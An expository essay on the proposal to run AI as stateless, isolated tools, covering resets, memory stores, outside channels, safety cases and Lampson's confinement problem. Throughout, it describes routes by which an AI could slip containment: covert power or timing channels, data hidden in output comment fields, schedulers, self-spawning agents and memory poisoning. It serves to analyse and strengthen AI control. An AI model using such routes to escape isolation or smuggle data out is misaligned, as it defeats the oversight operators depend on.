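# AI Tools Without Lasting Memory or Outside Channels: The Design and the Arguments For and Against It

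## The proposal: AI tools that forget each task and reach nothing outside it

One proposal for using powerful AI safely is to run it as a tool, on one bounded task at a time. The operators give the system only the information the task needs and connect it to nothing beyond the task's input and output. Once it delivers its result, they reset it to its starting state so that it keeps nothing it learned. The idea took shape between 2012 and 2023, mostly in the writing of K. Eric Drexler, an engineer whose earlier work helped found nanotechnology. The proposal responds to the worry that an AI system more capable than its makers might form its own plans and carry them out against their wishes. Supporters hold that a system under these restrictions lacks what such plans require. Critics reply that a capable system can infer much of what people withheld from it, that an answer can do damage by itself,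 and that users will combine harmless tools into something that is no longer a tool.

### How a language model runs

The present debate centres on language models, which are programs that continue a text. The information a model has before it is given a task is stored in its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. The weights don't change after training. They hold the grammar of French, the strength of common steels and the plot of Macbeth, mixed together in a form that nobody can simply read off. The model's only other information is its context: the instructions, any documents the user attaches, and the text the model has produced so far.

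The program produces an answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It uses the weights and the context to compute a probability for every possible next token, draws one according to those probabilities, and adds it to the context. It repeats this until it draws a token that marks the end. Because the draw is random, the same question can get different answers. A run is one use of the system, from receiving a task to delivering the result. When the run ends, the operator's software discards the context, and the weights are unchanged. An operator can load the same weights onto thousands of machines at once. Each running copy is an instance. Instances share everything that training put into the weights, but they don't share what happens in their runs.

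Andrikopoulos (2026), in *Tuning the Stochastic Machine*, puts this in the terms of his own trade, systems engineering. The weights are like a chip, which nobody can alter after it leaves the factory. The context is like a computer's working memory, which empties when the power goes off, so that every session is a cold start. He calls a component stateless when it retains nothing between requests, and a bare language model meets that definition. Some of the wiring around the models now meets it too. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI assistants to other software, dropped its session identifier in the specification finalised on 28 July 2026, so any server can answer any request without a record of earlier ones. (The change concerns the connection. A database at the far end keeps its records as before.)

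People who use an AI assistant may still find that it remembers them. This happens because a program outside the model saves notes during one run and adds them to the context of a later one. Any such store counts as persistent memory. Andrikopoulos compares these files to the configuration that a computer reads at every start-up. He wants them to be better maintained, because otherwise an expert's correction is lost when the session ends and the same mistake recurs a month later.

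Developers add the ability to act in much the same way. The model writes a line in an agreed format that requests, for example, a web search or a command on some machine. The surrounding program recognises the format, carries out the request and adds the results to the context. Engineers call these additions "tools", which can be confusing because in "tool AI" the tool is the whole system. The important point for the proposal is that memory and outside access are both additions, so whoever builds the surrounding program can leave them out.

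### Tool, agent and oracle

The *Tool AI* entry in the wiki of LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place, credits the term to Holden Karnofsky, who in 2012 was co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. People had repeatedly asked GiveWell to look at the Singularity Institute, a charity devoted to the dangers of advanced AI. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) declined to recommend it. One of his objections was that the institute assumed an advanced AI would be an agent, a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. He had already discussed the alternative, tool AI, with Jaan Tallinn, a supporter of the institute, in a phone call on 10 May 2011, published as Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011).

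His example was Google Maps. The software is far better than a person at planning routes. It scores the possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one, and the driver can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. Nothing in the program stands to gain from the driver's choice, so it has no reason to trick anyone. Karnofsky generalised this into two short sets of instructions:

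- A tool (1) calculates which action A would maximise some parameter P, given an existing data set D, and (2) summarises the calculation for the user, including what A would probably cause and which other actions score well.
- An agent (1) makes the same calculation and (2) carries out A.

A tool AI returns an answer or a product for a person to use and takes no action in the world itself. Map software that displays a route is a tool, but the same route planner connected to a car's steering is part of an agent. Both search for the best action in the same way, and the intelligence lies in that search, so on this view a tool loses no intelligence by leaving the action to a person.

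Some people Karnofsky talked to objected that a system has to gather data to score its options, and that gathering data is a kind of action. He answered that the tool treats its data set, D, as fixed. If more data would help, the tool can report what to collect and why, and a person decides whether to collect it. This reply matters more to the later proposal than to Karnofsky's own, because it is the first to limit what the system may learn during a task.

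An oracle is a tool AI whose only output is answers to questions. Writers at the time often used the word for an agent with its own aims that people have locked in a box and made to answer questions, but Karnofsky said he did not mean this. People who use a boxed agent depend on the box to hold back its aims, and his tool had none. He thought it was a category error to describe the tool as wanting something, and that a bad answer from it would be a mistake rather than a deception.

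It is doubtful how much of this carries over to language models. Karnofsky's argument covers any AI in which the programmers can separate step (1) from step (2), and he suspected, without much confidence, that intelligence always comes in such separable steps. But a language model's steps are produced by training, and no programmer can point to the line where the scoring stops and the summary begins, or check that the summary reports the scoring accurately. There is still a cruder separation, because the model outputs text and the operator decides whether any machinery acts on it. So it is still fairly simple to build a system that takes no action itself. But Google Maps is weak evidence that such a system would also have no reason to mislead its users.

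Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, replied a month later. According to LessWrong's summary, he argued that tool AI posed similar specification and safety problems, and that few leading thinkers in the field were proposing it.

### From distillation to stateless services

Karnofsky's proposal removed the step in which the AI acts. Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, added limits on what the system knows and what it retains. The report came out of a talk he gave in December 2014 at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. He traces the ideas further back, to strategies for managing untrustworthy AI that he described to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky around 1990.

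Drexler assumes a hard case. AI systems have reached the point of rapid, open-ended self-improvement, nobody can read what is inside them, commercial pressure makes sure that people will use them regardless, and no one has a full solution to the problem of controlling a superintelligent agent. The design is a stopgap for that period. It would buy time, and might let people put very capable systems to work on the control problem itself. He names five measures:

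- Intelligence distillation controls what the system contains at the outset, by producing the most compact program that can still learn ("MDL" stands for minimum description length, a measure of compactness).
- Knowledge metering controls what information goes in afterwards.
- Checkpoint/restart controls what the system retains, by starting each task from the same saved state.
- Focused curricula train narrow specialists.
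- Modular architectures combine the specialists for practical work.

Checkpoint/restart, which later discussion calls a reset, returns the system to one fixed starting state before each run. Drexler presents it as ordinary good engineering, since a system that begins every task in the same state behaves consistently and is easier to debug. But he writes that the five measures by themselves "cannot ensure safety", because people could combine safe specialists into a system with effectively unconstrained abilities.

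In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) turned the design into a general picture of where AI was heading. He expected general intelligence to arrive as a growing collection of services, including the service of developing new services, and saw no need for a single agent at the centre. His main example is translation, where the system takes in a text, returns a translation, and the task ends. He calls such tasks bounded and episodic. Learning happens in a separate development process that people direct. The product they release is stable and does not rewrite itself, so they can test it thoroughly beforehand.

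In the 2015 report, much of the safety came from the system's ignorance. A system that designed hypersonic aircraft would have no knowledge of politics and perhaps of any human language. The translator in the 2019 report should have as much knowledge as possible, including psychology, history and chemistry, because all of it improves the translation. Its safety comes from the limits of the task. The usual fear is that an intelligent system will try to preserve itself and acquire resources, because these help with almost any goal. Drexler replies that they help with goals with no fixed scope that concern the indefinite future. A system optimised to finish one bounded task has no use for them. Greater intelligence doesn't change this, he argues, borrowing the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thesis that any level of intelligence can serve any goal. The reply is a good one, but it depends on training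 having produced a system whose goals don't extend beyond the current run, a property called myopia. Drexler himself lists the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour as a subject for further study.

After language models arrived, Drexler restated the design for them in *The Open Agency Model*, early in 2023. People supply the goals as prompts. Several models propose plans, others criticise the proposals, and task-focused agents carry out the chosen plan in increments, under schedules and budgets. One large model could fill all of these roles. Some of the components act in the world, so the arrangement is broader than tool AI in the strict sense. A commenter on Drexler's post described a version closer to something an engineer could build. The system works in sessions of limited duration, takes in a stream of input, calculates an output, and clears its short-term variables at the end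 of each session. A separate check makes sure that the input resembles the system's training data.

Supporters in forum discussions that year recognised the pattern from commercial software, where it is called stateless microservices. Large websites consist of many small programs that each take a request in a fixed format, return a reply and keep nothing, so if one copy crashes, any other can take the next request. The comparison makes the proposal look much less like a sacrifice, since companies already build this way for reliability. But it is also awkward for the proposal, because web services rely on databases to store what the programs don't keep, such as a shop's customer records.

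Language models make the resets in the 2015 plan easy, because ending a run is enough to reset the model. But they undermine the plan's use of distillation, which was meant to produce a learner that knew almost no facts. A language model already has a large share of the written record in its weights, and operators who want to limit its knowledge can do little beyond limiting its context.

Drexler's general picture has nonetheless held up well enough to win him credit from inside the industry. In *My agents are working. Are yours?*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, praises him for seeing, before ChatGPT, that people would first meet powerful AI as a set of steadily improving services rather than one inscrutable agent. But services and agents have arrived together, as the title of Clark's piece suggests, and the spread of assistants with memory has since moved practice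 further from the rest of Drexler's design.

### Three needs and three restrictions

The argument for the design concerns harm that an AI causes on its own initiative. A person may also ask a tool for something dangerous and get it. Drexler counts this among the risks of AI services, and resetting the tool does not prevent it.

In his 2015 report Drexler sketched the path to a dangerous agent. A system gains broad knowledge of the world, develops explicit long-range goals, makes plans for action on a global scale, and has effective means to put them into effect. The supporters' case is easiest to judge with its premises laid out:

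1. To do large-scale harm on its own account, an AI needs knowledge of its situation, time to build up a plan, and a way to act.
2. A system that receives only what its task requires lacks the knowledge.
3. A system that its operators reset before every run lacks the time.
4. A system in isolation, with no outside channel, lacks the way to act. (An outside channel is any path by which a run can affect, or learn from, something beyond its assigned input and output.)
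5. Therefore such a system cannot do large-scale harm on its own account.

Common sense supports Premise 1. An AI trying to take over a company's computers would have to find out how they are laid out and who watches them, try things that fail, wait for an opening, and at some point send a command to a machine. Projects of that size can rarely be finished in one session, and all of them require action as well as thought.

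Two features make the argument stronger than it may look. First, the harm requires all three things, so the operators have to deny the AI only one of them, and the other two restrictions serve as backups. Second, the argument doesn't depend on what the AI wants. Much other AI safety research tries to give a system good aims, and researchers then have to check whether it has them, which is very hard when nobody can read the weights. Limits on what goes in, what stays and what comes out work the same way whether or not anyone understands the system's internals. If the system is also myopic, as Drexler expects of well-trained services, it would not pursue a long plan even where it could, but the argument is meant to hold even if the system isn't myopic.

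In the appendix to the 2015 report, Drexler applies his measures to engineering design. A conversational program discusses requirements with the user, a second program turns them into a formal and essentially physical description, and specialist programs generate candidate designs and test them in simulation. A simpler version might design a bracket to hold a customer's pump against a wall. The service receives a specification that gives the load, the positions of four bolt holes, the material and the maximum weight. The model tries out shapes, runs each through a simulator inside the sealed system, drops those that bend too far, and returns a design file. The operator's software then erases the context and every working file, and loads the starting state for the next order. This is stricter than Drexler's version, which keeps a catalogue of successful designs so that the system can improve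 with experience.

| What a harmful plan needs | What that would mean for the part service | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of its situation | Learning who ordered the bracket, what the pump is for, and who inspects the designs | The input contains the specification and nothing else |
| Time to build up a plan | Carrying an unfinished scheme from one order to the next | The reset after each design file |
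| A way to act | Sending a message, running a command on another machine, paying someone | Isolation: only the design file leaves |

The restrictions also depend on one another more than the table suggests. If the service is connected to a shared folder, perhaps to fetch standard bolt sizes, and can also write to it, one run can leave a note that a later run can find. The service then has persistent memory despite the reset. If the folder also holds customers' files, the limit on knowledge fails too, so a single fault in the isolation has defeated all three restrictions.

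The backup restrictions add less protection if a single mistake can defeat all of them. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the three restrictions fails in one run out of a hundred. If the failures are independent, all three fail together in one run out of a million. If one mistake, such as the open folder, causes most of the failures, all three fail together in closer to one run out of a hundred. Drexler asked in 2015 which of his measures would fail independently and which would share a common mode of failure, and he left the question open.

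Even when every restriction works, the bracket service shows weaknesses in the premises. The specification does not mention pumps or inspectors, but the model's weights contain a lot of information about both, and a load and a bolt pattern may be enough for it to guess what was left out. The reset keeps a plan from growing across runs but does not prevent planning within one, so the length of a run matters, as do the time and budget limits that Drexler put on bounded tasks in 2023. The design file has to leave the system, because that is the point of the service, and somebody is going to build what it describes. Finding a shape that meets a specification also means working back from an end to the means, and Drexler concedes that such reasoning forms a continuum that includes both circuit design and strategic planning.

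## What counts as memory, and what a reset removes

When the operator of the bracket service erases the context, the model loses the specification, the shapes it tried and any reasoning it wrote along the way. Anything the run recorded elsewhere remains, so a reset is complete only if the operator has identified and cleared every place where information could survive.

According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of systems that keep state between tasks, researchers commonly separate parametric memory (the weights) from non-parametric memory (stores outside the model). Judging what a reset removes requires finer categories, because a saved transcript behaves differently from a file of notes, and a run can also change things that people wouldn't call a store.

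| Where something survives | Example from the part service | Does erasing the context remove it? | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updated weights | The company trains the model further on last month's orders | No | Going back to the weights from before that training |
| A memory store | A program saves the note "this customer likes thick flanges" and adds it to later orders | No | Deleting the note and everything derived from it |
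| A transcript handed to the next run | A customer wants a revision, so the software loads the record of Monday's order | Only if no other copy exists | Deleting the record and starting from a bare specification |
| Changes in the world | A file on the customer's disk, a bracket on a wall, an engineer's habits | No | Separate work in each case, and sometimes nothing |

The weights are the slowest way for a model to retain information from a run. They stay fixed while the model is in use, so the information reaches them only if somebody keeps a record of the run and later trains the model on it. After that, erasing the context does not remove the information from the weights, and nobody can find the relevant sentence there and delete it.

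Users' habits are even harder to undo. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) uses the term "calibration debt" for a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much they have independent grounds to. Satisfactory use widens the gap because people stop checking. The article is a perspective piece with no new data, though it draws on experiments in which users often accepted wrong recommendations. An engineer who has received two hundred good brackets may approve the next one without checking it, and nothing the operator does to the server will change that. The same engineer can also act as the tool's memory by pasting Monday's answer into Tuesday's order.

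### Checkpoint and restart

Drexler designed his 2015 reset for systems that might learn a good deal while they worked. Pieced together, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Developers train a specialist on a chosen body of knowledge. They may then compress it again, so that it keeps its skill but can no longer learn.
2. They save its complete state as a checkpoint.
3. For each task, the operator loads a fresh copy of the checkpoint.
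4. The task enters through a fixed interface, in the notation of the field, such as a physical specification or a mathematical expression.
5. The copy works on the task, and its internal state may change in whatever way the work requires.
6. The result leaves through a fixed interface, and the operator discards the used copy. The next task starts again at step 3.

A reset replaces the used copy of the system with a saved checkpoint, so the operator doesn't have to find and undo everything the run altered, which would be hopeless in a system whose internals nobody can read. But the reset restores only what the checkpoint covers. A shared folder next to the system is outside the checkpoint, so any changes the run made there remain.

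Drexler's reason for wanting this concerns knowledge as much as time. He notes that tasks in some fields carry significant information about seemingly unrelated matters. One bracket order reveals very little, but a thousand from the same customer could reveal how many pumps a plant has, how heavy they are and when the plant is expanding. If every order goes to a fresh copy, no copy sees more than one.

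Restoring a checkpoint also restores any flaws it had. Drexler proposes restarting development from an earlier checkpoint that predates the problem. He assumes that such a checkpoint exists, either because the ability to improve AI systems arrives before dangerous agency does, or because developers can arrange for it to. This is hard to confirm for a language model, because the operator may not know what flaws the weights contain, even when loading the same weights every time.

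### The catalogue of finished products

A strict reset is wasteful. If two customers order the same bracket in the same week, the service solves the same problem twice. Drexler therefore describes a more relaxed policy that lets the system accumulate only its finished products, in a canonical form (a single standard way of writing each object down). His examples are mathematical theorems, digital circuits and new mechanical configurations.

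In his engineering system, the programs that test candidate designs pass some of them to a curator. The curator stores and indexes those that are new enough and perform well enough, and the programs that generate designs can look them up. Over time the catalogue works like a set of provisional rules, such as which shape to start from for a given load and bolt pattern. Programmers call the technique memoization, which means saving the answer to a calculation to avoid repeating it.

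The catalogue is persistent memory by the definition used here, since one run writes to it and later runs read it. A service with a catalogue is therefore not stateless, but it still controls what type of thing persists. For theorems, that seems an excellent tradeoff, because a proof-checking program can verify a theorem without information about who proved it or why. The tradeoff is nearly as good for brackets, because the simulator can retest a stored design before anyone reuses it.

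An entry becomes a problem when it holds more than the design. Suppose the file format has a comment field, and one entry reads "for the Hull plant, replaces a cracked part, urgent". The comment is true and might be useful, but it gives every later run that opens the entry information about a plant in Hull, a failure and a deadline. Drexler wants the curator to store designs as compact, parameterised descriptions, which would be safer because it would leave the comment out. He recommends this form because it reduces the information content of each entry and usually makes the design apply more widely.

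Even with compression, any output that a later run reads can carry information that the operators didn't intend to pass on. A catalogue with clean entries also reveals to later runs what earlier customers ordered, which brings back some of the accumulation that the reset prevents. A company could keep a separate catalogue for each customer, or admit only designs that several customers have needed, but either rule would make the catalogue less useful.

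### Where a run ends

On Tuesday the customer asks for Monday's bracket in aluminium. The operator has reset the model, and the software starts a fresh instance with the whole of Monday's transcript in its context. The new instance has all the text that Monday's instance had, including any half-finished scheme written there. For the proposal, the important question is whether a plan can grow over time, and here it can, just as if Monday and Tuesday were a single run.

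In forum discussions in 2023, some defenders of the design counted this as a strength. Because all the state is in the text, a user can continue a long task in a new session and even switch to a different model partway. This is convenient, but it works only because the transcript serves as memory, so an operator who allows it has to inspect transcripts as carefully as any other memory store. As a stricter alternative, the part service can send Tuesday's instance only the finished design and the original specification with one line changed, leaving out everything else Monday's instance wrote while producing the design.

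Running a stateless model in a loop raises the same problem on a shorter timescale. Natangelo (2025) explains in *The Narrative Continuity Test* that software has to resend the entire conversation to the model with each new message. Even an ordinary chat is therefore a loop that feeds a stateless model's output back into it. Agents run this way for hours. When the context fills up, a supervising program typically asks a language model to summarise it, then replaces it with the summary. Such a system can pursue one project across thousands of calls to a stateless model.

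"Stateless" has to describe the whole system, and somebody has to decide when a run is over. A task like "Design this bracket" ends with a design file, but "Keep our parts up to date" has no final result, so an operator who waits for one will never reset the system. The bounded tasks and time limits in Drexler's later proposals are therefore part of the definition of a reset, because without them the reset may never happen.

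Some stores are easy to overlook because they contain no text. Processing a long context takes a lot of computation, so systems save the intermediate numbers and reuse them when the same text appears again. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a reasoning system in which these saved numbers could lead to a different decision than a fresh calculation from the same visible text. The saved numbers carried information from the context in which they were first computed, and an operator who compared only the text would have seen no difference. The survey also covers a memory design that updates a matrix of numbers during use while the learned weights stay fixed, so the memory is stored neither in those weights nor in a file that people can read. A strict reset has to clear both the saved numbers and the matrix.

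### An inventory of one coding agent

How many routes past a reset does a working system have? Takashita (2026), in *Reachability, Not Observation*, tried to count them. The paper is a preprint from September 2026 with a single author, at Waseda University's School of Law, and it has not been through peer review. Takashita asked a commercial coding agent, during one session, to list every tool that its surrounding software offered and to sort the tools by their effects. The agent listed 143 tools with ten kinds of effect. Six of those kinds leave something behind that survives a reset of the context:

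- committing changes to the code repository
- changing something in an external service
- publishing
- sending a message
- scheduling a future start
- starting another agent

Of the 143 tools, 66 have such effects. Most of these are plain changes in the world. The scheduler is more unusual because it amounts to a memory store. It lets the agent arrange for software to restart the agent later with a message the agent wrote.

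Removing the tools that the inventory classes as reaching the network closed none of the six channels, and Takashita concludes that an operator who cuts the network has not made the agent forget. That conclusion holds only in a narrow sense. Tools that send messages or change external services also need a connection, and they fall outside the network class only because the inventory sorts tools by effect. Cutting every connection would presumably close several of the six channels. Takashita's observation that the agent does its useful work through these same channels is stronger. For example, a coding agent that cannot commit code avoids this kind of carry-over but is of little use to a programmer.

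Six may not be a typical number. The agent classified the tools from their descriptions, nobody watched a reset, and the inventory doesn't show which calls the software would have blocked. The count also depends on the set-up. The inventory leaves out file writing because it treats files in that hosted environment as lasting only for the session, but on a programmer's own laptop they would stay. Still, this one example shows that an operator can erase an agent's context and leave several ways for information to outlast the reset.

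Starting another agent differs from the other five because each new agent can start more. Takashita models this as a branching process, which is also used to model epidemics. If each agent tries to start *b* others, and the software approves each attempt independently with probability *p*, then each agent produces *m = bp* new ones on average. The population eventually dies out if *m* is 1 or less, and may grow without limit if *m* is above 1. With eight attempts per agent, the threshold is an approval rate of one in eight, so the population may grow without limit even if a reviewer refuses six out of seven requests. In simulations with *b* = 8, no population reached 100,000 agents at *m* = 0.9, but about 21% did at *m* = 1.1. A cap on the total number of agents limits the population at any approval rate. The assumption that approvals are independent would be false if the reviewer grew suspicious.

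### What persistent memory adds to the risk

Most tests of agents with memory involve an attacker. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) asked whether ordinary use makes such an agent less safe over time. In their example, an assistant at a medical practice stores notes on Patient A's diabetes and her family's heart trouble. Months later Patient B, who is also diabetic, asks about medication. Although every step works as designed, the assistant retrieves Patient A's records and uses them in its reply to Patient B.

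Violations caused by memory are hard to separate from those with other causes. The researchers ran an email agent on the mailbox of one Enron employee, 1,867 messages from January 2000 to August 2001, and violations accumulated steadily. They also accumulated for an agent without memory, because the company was heading for collapse and the emails were becoming more sensitive. So the researchers instead built a memory from the first part of a stream of interactions, froze it, and gave the agent a fixed set of test requests without letting it save anything. They repeated the test with memories built from longer and longer stretches, and also had the same model answer each request without memory. They counted a violation as memory-induced only if the answer with memory was unsafe, the answer without it was safe, and the unsafe content could be traced to a stored item.

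For office assistants, a language model judged the answers and agreed with human raters on about 91% of 855 pairs. For agents that work directly on a user's computer, the team planted unique marker strings in files of passwords and settings, then checked whether any appeared in the agent's replies, files or logs. In both settings, the rate of memory-induced violations tended to rise as the memory grew. Changing the order of the interactions made little difference, which suggests that the accumulated content was the cause.

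The rates are weak evidence about everyday use because the main test set consists of requests that had already caused trouble in a pilot. A random set showed the same upward trend at lower levels. The measure counts only the cases where memory turned a safe answer into an unsafe one, not the reverse. A system without memory therefore scores zero by construction, so the gap between systems with and without memory is expected. The important finding is the rise, which bears directly on the tool proposal. Drexler counted on a stable product that developers could test thoroughly before release, but an agent with six months of memory differs from the one they tested.

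Other work from 2026 examines how stored material becomes unreliable. *MemEvoBench* (2026) tested agents with misleading memories and found recurring patterns in the unsafe answers. For instance, a stored anecdote about coffee curing a migraine could outweigh medical guidance, and memories of profitable high-risk investments with no mention of losses led to overly optimistic advice. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how repeated summarising gradually changes a memory's content. Al-Tawaha and colleagues give an example in which a program condenses two severance payments, of £15,000 and £25,000, into a range for European staff. When a third employee asks what to expect, the agent promises £20,000, a figure that appears in neither source.

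Memory also gives attackers more time. An attack on a stateless system has to succeed within a single run, but Lin and colleagues emphasise that a false entry in memory can affect sessions long after the one in which it was stored. Kasneci and Kasneci warn that such entries become "silently authoritative", because the system later treats them as established knowledge.

The LessWrong essay *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* argues that a system that keeps learning in use will acquire new beliefs and behaviours, so its effective alignment may change after its developers have finished testing it. The experiments support a modest version of this claim. Behaviour does get worse in some respects as memory grows, but the failures Al-Tawaha and colleagues describe are leaks, stale facts and bad routines rather than new aims.

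### Memory that people can read

One compromise is to let the system keep a memory, but only in a form that people can read. Gerald Monroe, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, defended a version in which a person can read both the prompt and context a model receives and the output it returns. Others have suggested a monitor that reads everything a model saves. The 2023 discussions also proposed giving the saved notes to a different model to test whether it can continue the task equally well. If it can't, the notes may contain something other than what they appear to.

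There is some evidence that readable memory helps with correction. Lin and colleagues report an experiment in which agents' notes sometimes stated a user's claim more confidently than the user had, and editing those notes made the agents rely on the claim less. No one could edit a matrix of numbers this way. But an editor also has to know which entries were derived from which. In a study of agents that learn new skills from old ones, deleting the harmful skills recovered little of the lost performance. Also deleting everything derived from them recovered more, but not all of it.

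Al-Tawaha and colleagues found that violation rates rose among agents on users' computers even though the agents kept their memories as plain text files that anyone could open. In one of the team's examples, an agent writes itself a note on how to run a routine health check, follows the note in a later session, and exposes passwords. The result shows that readable files don't prevent violations by themselves, but it doesn't show that review fails, because nobody was reviewing the files during these tests.

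Even a legible memory file would be hard for a reviewer to judge. Patient A's record is accurate, and the assistant has good reason to keep it. It does harm only when Patient B asks a certain question, which no one reading the file in March could foresee. This is a reason to check memories when the system retrieves them as well as when it saves them. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that checks retrieved memories before the model writes its answer, and it caught 97% and 98% of the memory-induced violations in two held-out tests. Those figures don't account for false alarms, which would make the monitor tiresome to work with if there were many.

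Developers disagree about how an AI system's memory should be kept. *Springdrift* (2026), which presents a system for agents that run for weeks or months, argues that adding memory to a session-based model gives "recall without accountability, persistence without auditability". It proposes a memory that the system can add to but not delete from, so that an operator can reconstruct any past decision. Kasneci and Kasneci instead recommend "minimal, reviewable, and revocable persistence" as the safest default. A complete record is best for finding out what went wrong, but it also gives a later run the most material to misuse. An operator could keep the full log without that risk by storing it where people can read it but the model can't.

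Readable memory is better than unreadable memory, but it is a weaker safeguard than Drexler's catalogue. The catalogue restricts what kind of thing may persist, and a simulator or proof checker can test each entry. No program can test a note such as "this customer likes thick flanges" in that way. A service that can manage with finished products alone has little reason to keep notes.

### Memory and continuity

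A system has memory if it stores information, and continuity if it carries aims, commitments or unfinished plans from one run to the next. It can have either without the other.

Natangelo, a physician, gives an example of memory without continuity. A user mentions a food allergy in the first session. When the conversation turns to meal planning in the fifth, the allergy is still stored, but the software does not retrieve it and the model suggests a dish without regard to it. Natangelo regards this failure to maintain a commitment across sessions as a defect of present systems, which he says take their objectives anew from the latest prompt. A supporter of the tool proposal would want to preserve this reliance on the latest prompt.

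Without memory, continuity between runs comes from the model's weights. Suppose training has left the part model with a tendency to favour one supplier's bolt pattern whenever the specification leaves a choice. Every fresh instance will have the same tendency, even with no note, transcript or catalogue entry to pass it on. A reset removes what the last run learned about its customer, but however many times it is repeated, it will not remove the tendency, which is part of the starting state to which the operator returns the system. Whether a shared tendency can add up to a long-term aim is a separate question.

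## What counts as an outside channel, and what isolation can guarantee

An open folder can undo the reset and the limit on knowledge at the same time, so both of those restrictions depend on isolation. But the operator of the part service can't close every path between the system and the world, because a specification has to go in and a design file has to come out. Isolation removes the outside channels and leaves those two. The paths fall into four kinds:

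| Channel | In the part service | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned input | The specification | Fix the format and strip out whatever the task doesn't need |
| Assigned output | The design file | Limit its size and form, and check it before anyone uses it |
| Tools and networks | A web search, a parts database, a shared folder | Leave them out, or copy the needed data into the sealed system beforehand |
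| Unintended paths | A flaw in the software that contains the run, the time an order takes, the server's power use | Find them one by one, then close them or limit what they carry |

An assigned input can contain information that nobody meant to include. If customers are allowed to send a photograph of the wall where the bracket will go, it may also show other things in the room, such as a company name on a crate.

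Tools are easier to spot because somebody had to install them, but people tend to underestimate the ones that only read. A web search sends its query to another company's computers, so it carries information out as well as in.

### Isolation as a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. Several British industries already use them. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, worked out what such arguments could look like for advanced AI. They class isolation as a control argument, which grants that the system might be able to cause a catastrophe if it were free and claims that the restrictions prevent it. (Their comparison is with a robber who can't steal a diamond because he is in jail.) The isolation argument has two premises:

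1. The system can influence the world only through a small number of intended channels.
2. It is incapable of causing unacceptable outcomes through those channels.

There is also a prerequisite, which is that nobody steals the weights. A thief could run the same model with no isolation at all.

Clymer and colleagues rate each argument on practicality, maximum strength and scalability. They rate isolation's practicality "strong", meaning that it needs no fundamental research and that a leading AI company could do the remaining work within a year. They also rate its maximum strength "strong", meaning that at its best the argument could bring the risk of catastrophe below an acceptable level without help from other arguments. Their summary rates its scalability "weak", although a heading just below it reads "moderate". Their reasoning fits "weak". A moderate rating requires an argument to cover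 AI that automates at least half of the cognitive work in a large economy, weighted by economic value, and they think isolated systems can't do that because most such work involves interacting with the world.

So the low mark reflects the limited usefulness of a sealed system. Clymer and colleagues are fairly hopeful, up to a point, about preventing a breakout. A red team, a group that attacks the system on the developer's behalf, knows the defences, can try again after each failure and can use AI to help. But a system whose work people can no longer evaluate might find escape routes that no red team had considered. The high mark for strength depends on a wide safety margin. Their example was GPT-4, which in early 2024 seemed far from being able to copy its own weights out of the company. Developers have to establish that margin again for later models.

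*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, January 2026), which reviews 112 studies, breaks isolation into narrower claims. An access-limited claim is that the system cannot reach specified networks and data. A tool-use-limited claim is that it can run only the listed tools, and an actuation-limited claim is that it cannot command physical equipment. The part service would need all three: no internet access, no tools except the simulator, and no control of the milling machine. This is an improvement because an inspector can test each claim separately. The accompanying control argument is that, although the system could do serious harm, the restrictions hold, nobody will modify the system to get round them, and nobody will steal the weights.

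The reasoning is deductive, and Lee and colleagues warn that deduction needs stable premises and rarely suffices for behaviour that emerges from training. Their example is that a system with no external network access cannot exfiltrate (smuggle out) sensitive data. That doesn't strictly follow, because the part service could write one customer's details into the comment field of another customer's design file, and the data would leave in the delivered file. The three claims describe only what the system can reach, so the argument needs a second premise, that what the system is supposed to deliver is harmless.

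### The confinement problem

The first premise has a long history in computer security. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs somebody else's program on confidential data. The program needs the data to do its job, but it might also pass the data to the program's owner. The confinement problem is how to stop the program from sending information to anyone except the customer.

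Lampson listed the leaks he could think of. A program with memory can keep the data until the program's owner next calls it. It can also write the data to a file, send it in a message, or encode it in the bill, since the owner has to receive a copy. Even a program that only reads files can signal by opening and closing them, if another program can test whether a file is in use. A program can also vary its load on the machine, which another program will detect as changes in speed. Lampson sorted these leaks into storage, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, which nobody intended to carry information.

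His remedies resemble the tool proposal. A confined program must be memoryless, which he thought easy to enforce. A memoryless program that calls no other program is confined, but he called this rule of total isolation "quite impractical", because a program can hardly run without the operating system. His workable version lets a confined program call others if they are also confined or if the customer trusts them. The customer must also determine in advance what goes into the legitimate and covert channels. This means agreeing a price for the bill beforehand, as companies do with purchase orders. Controlling what the machine's speed reveals may mean slowing the program down or adding unneeded disk activity. If that is too wasteful, the customer can settle for limiting how much leaks.

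Lampson did not expect anyone to find a rigorous way of identifying every channel in even a moderately complex system. Steven Lipner replied in 1975. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, he concluded that operators can close storage and legitimate channels with little overhead, but that closing covert channels seems to carry an "unreasonable performance penalty". Hiding timing, for instance, would require giving every program a clock that depended only on its own activity, and users could still time the program with their own watches.

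How much of this matters for an AI tool? A covert channel needs a receiver, and Lampson's program had an owner waiting at the other end. A model that shapes its server's power use achieves nothing unless someone, or some other program, reads the meter and acts on it. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, do list power use among the ways an AI might pass messages to researchers or to distant third parties. For a single tool with no accomplice, though, this seems a minor worry. (Other instances of the same model are possible accomplices, and whether they could coordinate is a separate question.)

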